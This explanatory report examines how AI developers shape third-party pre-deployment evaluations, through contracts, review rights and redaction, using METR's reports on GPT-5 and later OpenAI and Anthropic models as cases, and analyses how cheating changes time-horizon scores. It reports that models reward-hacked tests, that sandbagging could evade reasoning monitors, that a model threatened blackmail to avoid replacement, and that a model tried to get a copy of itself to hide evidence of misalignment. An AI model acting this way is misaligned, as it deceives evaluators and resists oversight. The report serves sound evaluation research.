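# Developer involvement in interpreting pre-deployment AI evaluation results

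## How a test result becomes a published claim, and where the developer comes in

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, their own report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. They also work with third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test the model or review the company's evidence. These include the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network's ten members include the United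 States, the European Union and Japan.

Outside evaluators depend on the company they examine. It supplies the model, usually sees the results before the public does, explains some of them, and may review or cut the text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Whether this influence makes the published conclusions more or less accurate depends on what form it takes and when it occurs.

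### From transcript to report

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a computer network without human help. It builds a practice network, hides a secret code on one machine and gives the model fifty attempts to find it. The model works through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let it act on the task. Each attempt produces a transcript of every command and response. If the developer allows it, the transcript also includes the model's chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering or acting.

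A program checks each attempt for the secret code and counts 20 successes, a score of 40%. With only 50 attempts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Somebody then reads the transcripts and finds that in 9 of the 20 successes, the model got the code from a log file the evaluator had forgotten to delete, without breaking in. Scoring well through a shortcut the test did not intend is called reward hacking, and it is common. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The transcripts also show a fault in 10 of the 30 failures, where a tool timed out while the model was still making progress.

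If the evaluator counts the nine shortcuts as failures, the score drops to 22%. If it instead deletes the log file, lengthens the time limit and reruns all fifty attempts, it might get 17 successes without shortcuts, or 34%.

The 34% result applies only to one practice network. Going from transcripts and scores to a claim about what the model can do, or how risky it is, requires interpretation. To say that the model could break into a real company, the evaluator has to assume that the practice network resembles real ones. The evaluator also has to assume that its elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's strongest performance, came close to the model's limit. Because elicitation can fall short of that limit, tests give only a lower bound on risk, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Some evaluators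 express the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Drawing conclusions about risk from a time horizon requires the same assumptions. After interpreting the results, the evaluator drafts a report, the developer reads the draft, and the public gets the final version.

### Five things a developer may do

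Before the test, the developer gives the evaluator access to the model and facts about it. The developer's choice of model version can decide what the score measures. Bowen and colleagues distinguish a model without safety mitigations from the same model after the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added filters. A model that refuses to use hacking tools would score near zero on the practice network, and the evaluator would learn little about its hacking skill because the test would have measured its refusals. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that outside evaluators mostly tested the safeguarded version. They also found that Meta had described some of its own tests as run "without guardrails" although the models still refused. Evaluators cannot find out some other facts for themselves, such as whether the test's tasks appeared in the training data, so they must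 rely on an assurance, a statement by the developer that they cannot fully check.

The developer may offer an explanation for an odd result. For example, its engineers might say the ten timeouts occurred because they trained the model with a tool that waits longer. An evaluator can test that explanation by changing the time limit, but it can do little to check a claim like "we saw this in training and have since fixed it" unless it also gets the later model.

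The developer may also correct errors, such as a wrong version number, a miscounted run, or a forgotten log file. Almost nobody objects to this, because both sides can look up the answer. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. But a developer can also present an interpretation as a correction. The evaluator should treat "The score does not reflect real-world risk" as an interpretation, unlike "The score is 34%, not 40%," which is a correction.

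Redaction, the removal of confidential material, happens later, once there is a draft. Some redactions protect trade secrets, and others keep instructions for attacks from spreading. Brundage and colleagues accept shortened or redacted public versions as long as boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full version. By contrast, the Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, makes maximum transparency the default so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits. How much a redaction hinders readers depends on whether the missing passage supported the conclusion, which they cannot tell from the redacted version.

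Last, the developer may hold an approval right, a contractual power to stop publication until it consents. Outsiders rarely learn who holds one because, as Brundage and colleagues report, most assessments run on individually negotiated, confidential contracts. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its contracts. Even an unused approval right can affect a report, since an evaluator that expects a veto has a reason to write a milder draft.

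### Validity and independence

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim drawn from it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the usual short definition, the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. In the psychologist Samuel Messick's theory, as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) summarises it, researchers validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test itself. The same fifty attempts can therefore be good evidence that a model can exploit a weakly defended machine but poor evidence that it threatens banks.

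*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this into a procedure. The researcher defines the intended inference, states the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For the practice network, the conditions include a clean machine, a working tool, a realistic layout and a model that was trying. The developer is well placed to supply evidence about the tool, and perhaps about whether the model was trying, but it knows no more than a competent security tester about whether the layout is realistic.

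Many evaluation results cannot be checked against a known correct answer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a validity framework to tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity, the comparison of a test with a known standard, because the field has no established standard for what those tests are meant to measure. A developer and an evaluator who disagree about such a result therefore cannot resolve the disagreement by checking it against a standard, so it matters a good deal who makes the final decision about how to interpret it.

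*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can exercise their own judgement on method and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the computers and model access. It adds two conditions, the capability to run and repeat the tests and the continuity to keep doing so. An evaluator may be free to publish this year and still depend on access that somebody can withdraw before the next model.

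Independence does not guarantee a valid result, nor is it required for one. An evaluator that never speaks to the developer and publishes the 40% is independent but wrong. Another evaluator, whose contract gives the developer a veto, may publish the sounder 34% because the developer happened not to object. A reader who has seen neither the transcripts nor the correspondence cannot tell that the second report is better, and so has to use independence as a substitute for checks that only insiders can make. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

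### The case for asking the developer, and the case against

Because the developer trained the model, it knows which harness the model works best in and has records of past incidents, perhaps including a tendency to search for leftover files. An evaluator with a few weeks of access cannot rebuild that knowledge. A developer's engineer may recognise a broken test in an afternoon, so an evaluator that refuses all comment from the developer loses an easy way to catch errors. It would also be unfair to make a company answer for its evaluator's misconfigured tool.

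The developer also gains from a lenient interpretation of the results, because it can release on schedule and avoid awkward questions from customers and regulators. And it decides who tests its next model. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but that this is not enough, since an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who rely on industry infrastructure, even without explicit censorship.

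A developer can distort a result by reporting only some of the faults it finds, even if everything it says is true. Suppose its engineers read the fifty transcripts and notice both faults. Correcting for the log file lowers the score, while correcting for the timeouts raises it. If they mention only the log file, and the evaluator marks those nine attempts as failures, the published figure is 22% when it should be 34%. The evaluator's best protection is to check the failures as carefully as the successes, and to rerun the test where possible rather than rescore it.

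Even the developers' own association has reason to want companies not to steer how their results are interpreted. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. A confirmation means little if the company making the claim has steered the interpretation. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose running sensitive tests in secure environments where the company can neither observe nor influence them. That would keep the developer from tuning its model to the test. However, a faulty tool would go undiscovered until the run was over, so an evaluator that works this way needs time for a second run.

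### Outsiders misread results too

An interpretation can be unsound even when the developer has no part in it. In July 2025, twelve researchers at AISI made this point about scheming evaluations, which test whether a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Something similar had happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

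The critics argue that the claims often rely on anecdote, that the studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory behind them is weak or unclear, and that researchers often exaggerate their findings. The best-known anecdote comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, which describes the model deceiving a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and browsed the web for it. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which the critics accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves.

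Apollo Research's work on "in-context scheming" is harder to interpret. In one set-up, researchers told a model to pursue a goal at all costs, let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and watched whether it would disable an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues ask how scheming here differs from following instructions. They propose a harmless version of the experiment, in which a model is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is superior, and is watched to see whether it wavers. If it does, the original behaviour may have seemed menacing because of the cover story. They are also wary of treating a model's chain of thought as a reliable account of why it acted. In experiments where a planted hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20–30% of the time.

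Several of the criticized researchers responded publicly in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one of the disputed studies, Anthropic's Claude and other models threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, agreed that the team had removed the harmless options one by one and said the aim was a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", but he said the model could still have accepted its replacement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the team had said up front, in everything it published, that the test was artificial, and that researchers should not take all the blame for headlines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies. His paper compared conversations in which the model had reason to expect retraining with matched ones in which it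 had no such reason, a control that Summerfield and colleagues had praised.

Much of this dispute goes away once each side states exactly what it is claiming. A single case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails, but doesn't show how often the model would do so in an ordinary office. Mayne makes nearly the same distinction in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, arguing that an existence proof puts a threat on the list, but only a measure of propensity, the model's tendency to act that way, shows how much effort the threat deserves. If readers mistake an existence proof for a measure of propensity, money and researchers go to the wrong problems. Overclaiming also occurs outside research on scheming. Transformer reported that a review of 445 AI evaluations, by Mayne and colleagues at Oxford and AISI, found that papers frequently "make greater claims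 than the evidence warrants."

A developer's staff do not always favour the milder reading of a result, since the blackmail study was Anthropic's own. Most of these faults could also be found without inside knowledge. Summerfield and colleagues worked largely from published papers, and where they got stuck, as with the hints GPT-4 may have received, it was because the prompts and transcript were not public. The 2026 forum post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns that the cheap automated detectors used in this field make errors that surface only when a human reads the transcripts. Anyone with access to the transcripts, including the developer, can catch such errors.

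### What a reader can infer

Correction and blocking have different effects on what a reader may conclude, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, 200 of 1,000 new models (20%) have a serious problem. An evaluator reports a problem in 80% of the bad models and, by mistake, in 10% of the good ones. That makes 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so a model with an adverse report has a 67% chance (160 in 240) of having a serious problem. Of the 760 models without an adverse report, 40 (about 5%) have a serious problem.

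Now suppose the developers can correct errors, and this cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%. There are then 16 false alarms and 160 true ones, so a model with an adverse report has a 91% chance of having a serious problem. Suppose instead that the false alarm rate stays at 10% and the developers silently block half of all adverse reports, true and false alike. Then 880 models have no published adverse report, including 40 bad models that the evaluator missed and 80 that it caught. The chance that a model without a published adverse report has a serious problem rises to 14%.

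| What the developer does | Chance of a serious problem after a published adverse report | Chance when no adverse report appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 5% |
| Corrects errors, cutting false alarms to 2% | 91% | 5% |
| Does the same, but also talks the evaluator out of a quarter of its true alarms | 88% | 9% |
| Silently blocks half of adverse reports | 67% | 14% |
| Blocks half, with a public notice each time | 67% | 5%, if there is no notice either |

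In the third row, adverse reports look far more trustworthy than they did with no developer involved, so anyone who checked only the published alarms would call the corrections a success. But the corrections also make clean reports less reliable, and few people check those. Silent blocking is also worse than the table shows if developers can tell which alarms are true. If they used all 120 blocks on true alarms, the chance that a model with no published adverse report has the problem would rise to 18%, and the chance for a model with one would be only 33%.

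Publishing a notice of every block would fix most of this while preserving most of the secrecy. A clean report would mean 5% again, and readers who saw a notice should assume 67%, as they would after an adverse report. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. But a notice requires the public to know that a test took place, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes do not even disclose who their evaluators were.

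## What the developer may approve: METR's report on GPT-5 and OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI disclosed that METR had tested GPT-5, and METR published its own report on 7 August 2025, the day the model came out. In a note on independence, METR said that OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. Three months later, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, so the public can compare how OpenAI treated this report with what such contracts allow.

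METR had much more to work with on GPT-5 than on GPT-4, which it reported on in March 2023 as part of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Some people took the GPT-4 work for an audit, and METR later clarified that it was not one. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), with no right or duty to tell anyone outside OpenAI what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the release. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and it never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better than the versions METR had tested.

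### What METR tested

METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, according to Sato, a METR staff member writing on the forum LessWrong. METR recounts the main findings in its November 2025 report on a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had examined whether models like GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, "replicate" by acquiring computers and money and evading shutdown, or sabotage the company that built them. It concluded that further incremental development, meaning a step no bigger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to create danger through either of the first two routes. METR later conceded that this definition risked circularity, since the conclusion would hold only if the next model turned out not to be much better. In November it forecast six months ahead instead.

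METR's main measurement was GPT-5's time horizon. METR has a model attempt software tasks, most of which it has timed human contractors doing, and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a person needs. On this curve, GPT-5's success rate was 50% for tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% for tasks that take 26 minutes.

METR also read failed attempts by hand and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. An evaluator can find faults like these without the developer's help. When METR later dropped seven such tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by about 28%, to just under three hours. But METR calls this procedure highly biased, because it looked for broken tasks only among the failures.

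OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) and selected results from its own tests. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the post that contains the contract excerpts. METR used an AI monitor to search GPT-5's reasoning. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this search with detecting many cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

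On 1 August METR sent OpenAI an interim report. OpenAI therefore knew METR's provisional findings six days before the public read the final ones.

### The assurance checklist

A time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is reassuring only if the model could not have done far better. OpenAI might have had an internal tool that doubled the model's performance, or the model might have deliberately underperformed after training that taught it to keep such plans out of its chain of thought. METR could not exclude either possibility by running more tasks, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions it calls an assurance checklist. METR reports that the answers increased its confidence that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

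METR did not need OpenAI's answers to calculate the score. The answers supported the claim that the score was close to the model's real ability, which in turn supported the claim that the next models would be safe too.

METR removed some of the checklist's wording from the GPT-5 report, but for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it published a summary of OpenAI's answers and the assumption that each answer supported. METR took the answers as true without independently verifying any of them. The right-hand column of this table adds the nearest evidence that METR could gather or work out itself.

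| What METR assumed about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | What OpenAI told METR | METR's own related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, in which METR found no sandbagging |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Capabilities matched the growth in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no particular reason why the reasoning would be harder to monitor | The trend across earlier models, and METR's own impressions of the model |
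| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Trials of two other harnesses, both of which seemed to do worse |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions and kept some human oversight of security-critical ones | None, since an outside tester cannot observe this |
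| A time horizon of 20 hours was a reasonable upper limit for the next six months | Confidential information | A projection that reached 13 hours 25 minutes |

METR has better evidence on some of these assumptions than on others. One harness it tried, OpenAI's Codex, gave an estimated time horizon below an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for METR's usual harness. This makes it less likely that METR badly underestimated the model, although OpenAI might have had a better tool that METR didn't know about.

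The search for sandbagging relies more on what OpenAI told METR. METR's monitor flagged seven transcripts, and human readers judged all seven false alarms. The same kind of monitor had caught 79% of the sandbagging in an earlier set of artificial examples, but those examples put the sandbagging in the written reasoning. If training had taught GPT-5 to leave such reasoning out, the monitor could not have detected the sandbagging, and METR's only assurance that this had not happened was OpenAI's statement about the training. METR described its evidence on sandbagging as weak.

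Readers have to trust both METR and OpenAI on the 20-hour limit, because they can examine METR's projection but not the confidential information OpenAI gave METR. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. After OpenAI supplied the confidential information, METR felt able to defend 20 hours as a conservative limit.

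OpenAI also warned METR about a possible bug that METR could hardly have discovered in time. METR received its first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told it that the second was final. On 12 November OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's report uses results collected after that warning, except where it says otherwise. Without the warning, METR might have published figures for a faulty model, but the warning left METR only two days to repeat tests and check transcripts before it sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

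### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

In a LessWrong discussion of the GPT-5 report, Sato wrote that METR had redacted further details and specific language about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

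This is useful to know, especially the part about tone, since a company's lawyers are more likely to ask for a milder adjective than for a different result. But METR read all the material before reaching its conclusions, so it could hold the same view after cutting some of that material from the report. Readers need the evidence to decide whether METR was right.

The checklist matters most here, because small differences in wording can change what a company has promised. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summary, OpenAI denied "direct" training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A careful reader would ask about indirect pressure. For example, if a company penalised bad behaviour only in a model's final answers, the model might also learn to conceal the reasoning behind it. Readers of the GPT-5 report were less able to ask such questions because they saw less of the wording. The longer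 extracts would also have let outsiders judge whether METR had understood the model's reasoning correctly.

Sato's list is still better than no list. It tells readers which parts of the argument they are taking on trust, without revealing any of OpenAI's secrets. More readers would have seen it if it had been in the report instead of a forum reply.

### The contract excerpts

OpenAI published its contract excerpts on 19 November 2025, the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which evaluator signed which contract. They probably come from more than one kind of agreement, since two refer to the evaluator as a "Supplier" and the other refers to a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher".

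A clause on research publications lets the evaluator use its work product (what it creates or discovers during the tests) for research and academic publication, but only if the use is non-commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI for review and written approval before any publication.

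The second condition is stricter than it looks because the definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the evaluator made or discovered by using them. If an evaluator runs an unreleased model on tasks it wrote itself and calculates a score, that score is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI did none of the work and may have learned the result only from the evaluator.

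Another excerpt, a general confidentiality clause, is broader. It makes the terms of the agreement and all of the evaluator's work product confidential, whether or not the model is public. It exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. An evaluator bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval. OpenAI's decision to publish the excerpts is more valuable because its evaluators might not have been free to publish them.

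The remaining excerpt lists what the evaluator may disclose. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. A non-commercial research publication may include anything OpenAI has approved in writing. It may also include results from versions OpenAI has made generally available, but the clause expressly excludes results from versions the public never received. The evaluator may also make disclosures that a law or court requires, provided it tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning to a regulator does not obviously fall under that wording, though whistleblower laws might protect it.

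Whether an evaluator needs approval to publish a result can depend on which version of the model it tested. Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before release, that an early checkpoint lies about its work in 30% of attempts. OpenAI retrains the model and releases it, and the same test on the public version gives 5%. The clause just described lets the evaluator publish the 5% without approval. It may publish the 30% only with OpenAI's approval, or after two years if the figure is not a trade secret. The clause on research publications requires written approval for both figures, because that requirement does not end when the model is released. If OpenAI decides that the model is too dangerous to release, there is no public version to test, and the evaluator cannot publish anything about the model without permission until the two years have passed.

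Before a launch, a company can reasonably want to keep rivals from learning about its next product through a tester, and it would share less with testers without confidentiality. This reason doesn't apply to keeping an evaluator's findings about an old checkpoint confidential after the launch. The excerpts also include no deadline for OpenAI's answer, no list of acceptable reasons for refusing and no appeal process, although the full contracts may contain some of these.

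### Confidentiality, accuracy and an informal understanding

OpenAI and METR describe the purpose of OpenAI's review differently. OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside assessments to ensure "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and it names METR's GPT-5 report as one it reviewed this way. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety or risk.

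The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI corrected a few dates and version numbers. But a power to check accuracy can reach much further than a power to check confidentiality, because a company can dispute the accuracy of almost any sentence, while it has to point to a secret in a passage to remove it as confidential. The excerpts don't separate facts from interpretations, so the limit on OpenAI's review came from the informal understanding, which METR could not have enforced against a written right of approval.

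METR's contract may have been less restrictive than the strictest excerpts. METR says it could publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, which resembles the clause that exempts results obtained from released models. It also takes no payment for this work, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Even without payment, METR depends on OpenAI for access to its next unreleased model.

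### How OpenAI used its right, and what the right allowed

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has almost the same note as its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal team again required review and approval. METR (2026) says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

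The published text gives some support to METR's account of how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI let METR report that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It also approved a reference to internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI would have removed that reference first if it had used its right to remove everything embarrassing.

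But METR's most important conclusions were the ones that OpenAI could have blocked. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so it was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It also argued that OpenAI would probably notice more serious misalignment, because OpenAI had detected and reported the bad behaviour in the incidents. Another evaluator might have looked at the same incidents and concluded that OpenAI was losing control of its models. Under these terms, OpenAI could have approved the first conclusion and blocked the second, so readers would have seen only the reassuring one.

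METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details without those details spreading, and that a trial arrangement avoids the friction of formal oversight. This is a good argument for letting a company remove particular secrets, but a weaker one for letting it block a conclusion, because an evaluator can usually state a conclusion without revealing the secret. METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which the companies it covered had no right to approve. The GPT-5.6 Sol report came later, so these terms had not yet become the rule for reports on single models.

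### A different arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5

The order of work was different for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) says it drafted a summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

In one way, this invitation to edit gives the developer more room than OpenAI's review did, since it covers wording and emphasis as well as secrets. But METR had to accept the edited text before it appeared under METR's name. A sign-off protects an evaluator from endorsing a sentence it disbelieves, but protects less well against many small changes that are each tolerable. The best remedy for those would be to publish the first draft, or a list of the edits, alongside the final text.

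The system card also contains Anthropic's own account of what outside testing showed, and METR's sign-off on its summary does not cover that account. METR had asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had access for ten business days, used five tasks for its capability tests, and called the evaluation preliminary. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that an outside evaluator had checked the determination, when METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance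 with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

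## How to count cheating: METR's tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and supplied much of the evidence in it. METR needed that evidence because the model cheated so often that the main measurement ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of their tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The model then attempts each task several times (METR now uses six runs), and METR labels each run a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR counts a run as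 a success when its score meets a threshold based on human performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the labels, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. With natural logarithms, the formula of Kwa and colleagues for the chance of success, p, comes to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the labels. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

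An invented example shows how much the labels matter. A model makes ten runs at each of four task lengths, and reviewers find that it cheated in six of its runs on the longer tasks.

| Task length | Honest successes | Successes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the evaluator marks the six cheating runs as failures, the best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 1.09. This curve predicts 9% success on the 16-hour tasks, close to the 10% in the data. If the evaluator marks the same runs as successes, the time horizon rises to 8.6 hours. Relabelling 15% of the runs more than quadruples the time horizon, partly because more runs count as successes, and partly because the curve is much flatter (β falls to 0.48) and so reaches 50% at a longer task length. Dropping the six runs gives 2.5 hours.

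Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs to get a 95% interval. Resampling shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. It doesn't change any run's label, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about whether cheating should count.

### GPT-5.4 and the work of reviewing transcripts

METR wrote in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks. It now checks for this before publishing a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore.

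This review more than halved the result for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published time horizons in April 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's successes would initially have given it a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the correction removed a little over three months of apparent progress.

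OpenAI rightly recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. But its own account of GPT-5.4 gives only the two estimates, with no count or example of the disqualified runs. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its full reports, had no entry for GPT-5.4 in early May 2026.

A long time horizon helps sell a model but also brings it closer to the danger thresholds in the company's own safety rules, so a developer does not always want the higher figure. Counting cheating as failure suits a company that wants to stay below those thresholds. This was already METR's standard method when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that anyone chose the rule to suit the result.

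### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on ReAct, one of its standard harnesses. The Decoder widened this to "more than any model before it" in the headline of *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The wider claim is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber tests and the older GPT-5.5 in 15%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can change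 how often a model cheats.

METR published the time horizon under three scoring rules. The last column gives the assumption under which each figure would measure what the model can do without cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
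| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these runs as on the rest |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Exploiting a bug takes as much skill as doing the work |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about thirteen months of progress at the recent doubling time. No interval in the table covers this gap, because each is calculated on the assumption that its own scoring rule is correct.

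All three assumptions are hard to defend. A model that finds a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. But the reviewers may also have missed some cheating and counted it as success, which would make 11.3 hours too high. Discarding the cheating runs favours the model if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because many of those runs would otherwise have been failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Without failures on long tasks, little pulls the curve down, which probably explains why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

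METR would have had difficulty measuring this model with its tasks even if the model had never cheated. METR warns that its current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and even the lowest estimate has an interval extending to 40 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. The top of the curve therefore depends on a few tasks, mostly of uncertain length, and relabelling even a handful of runs there can change the result substantially.

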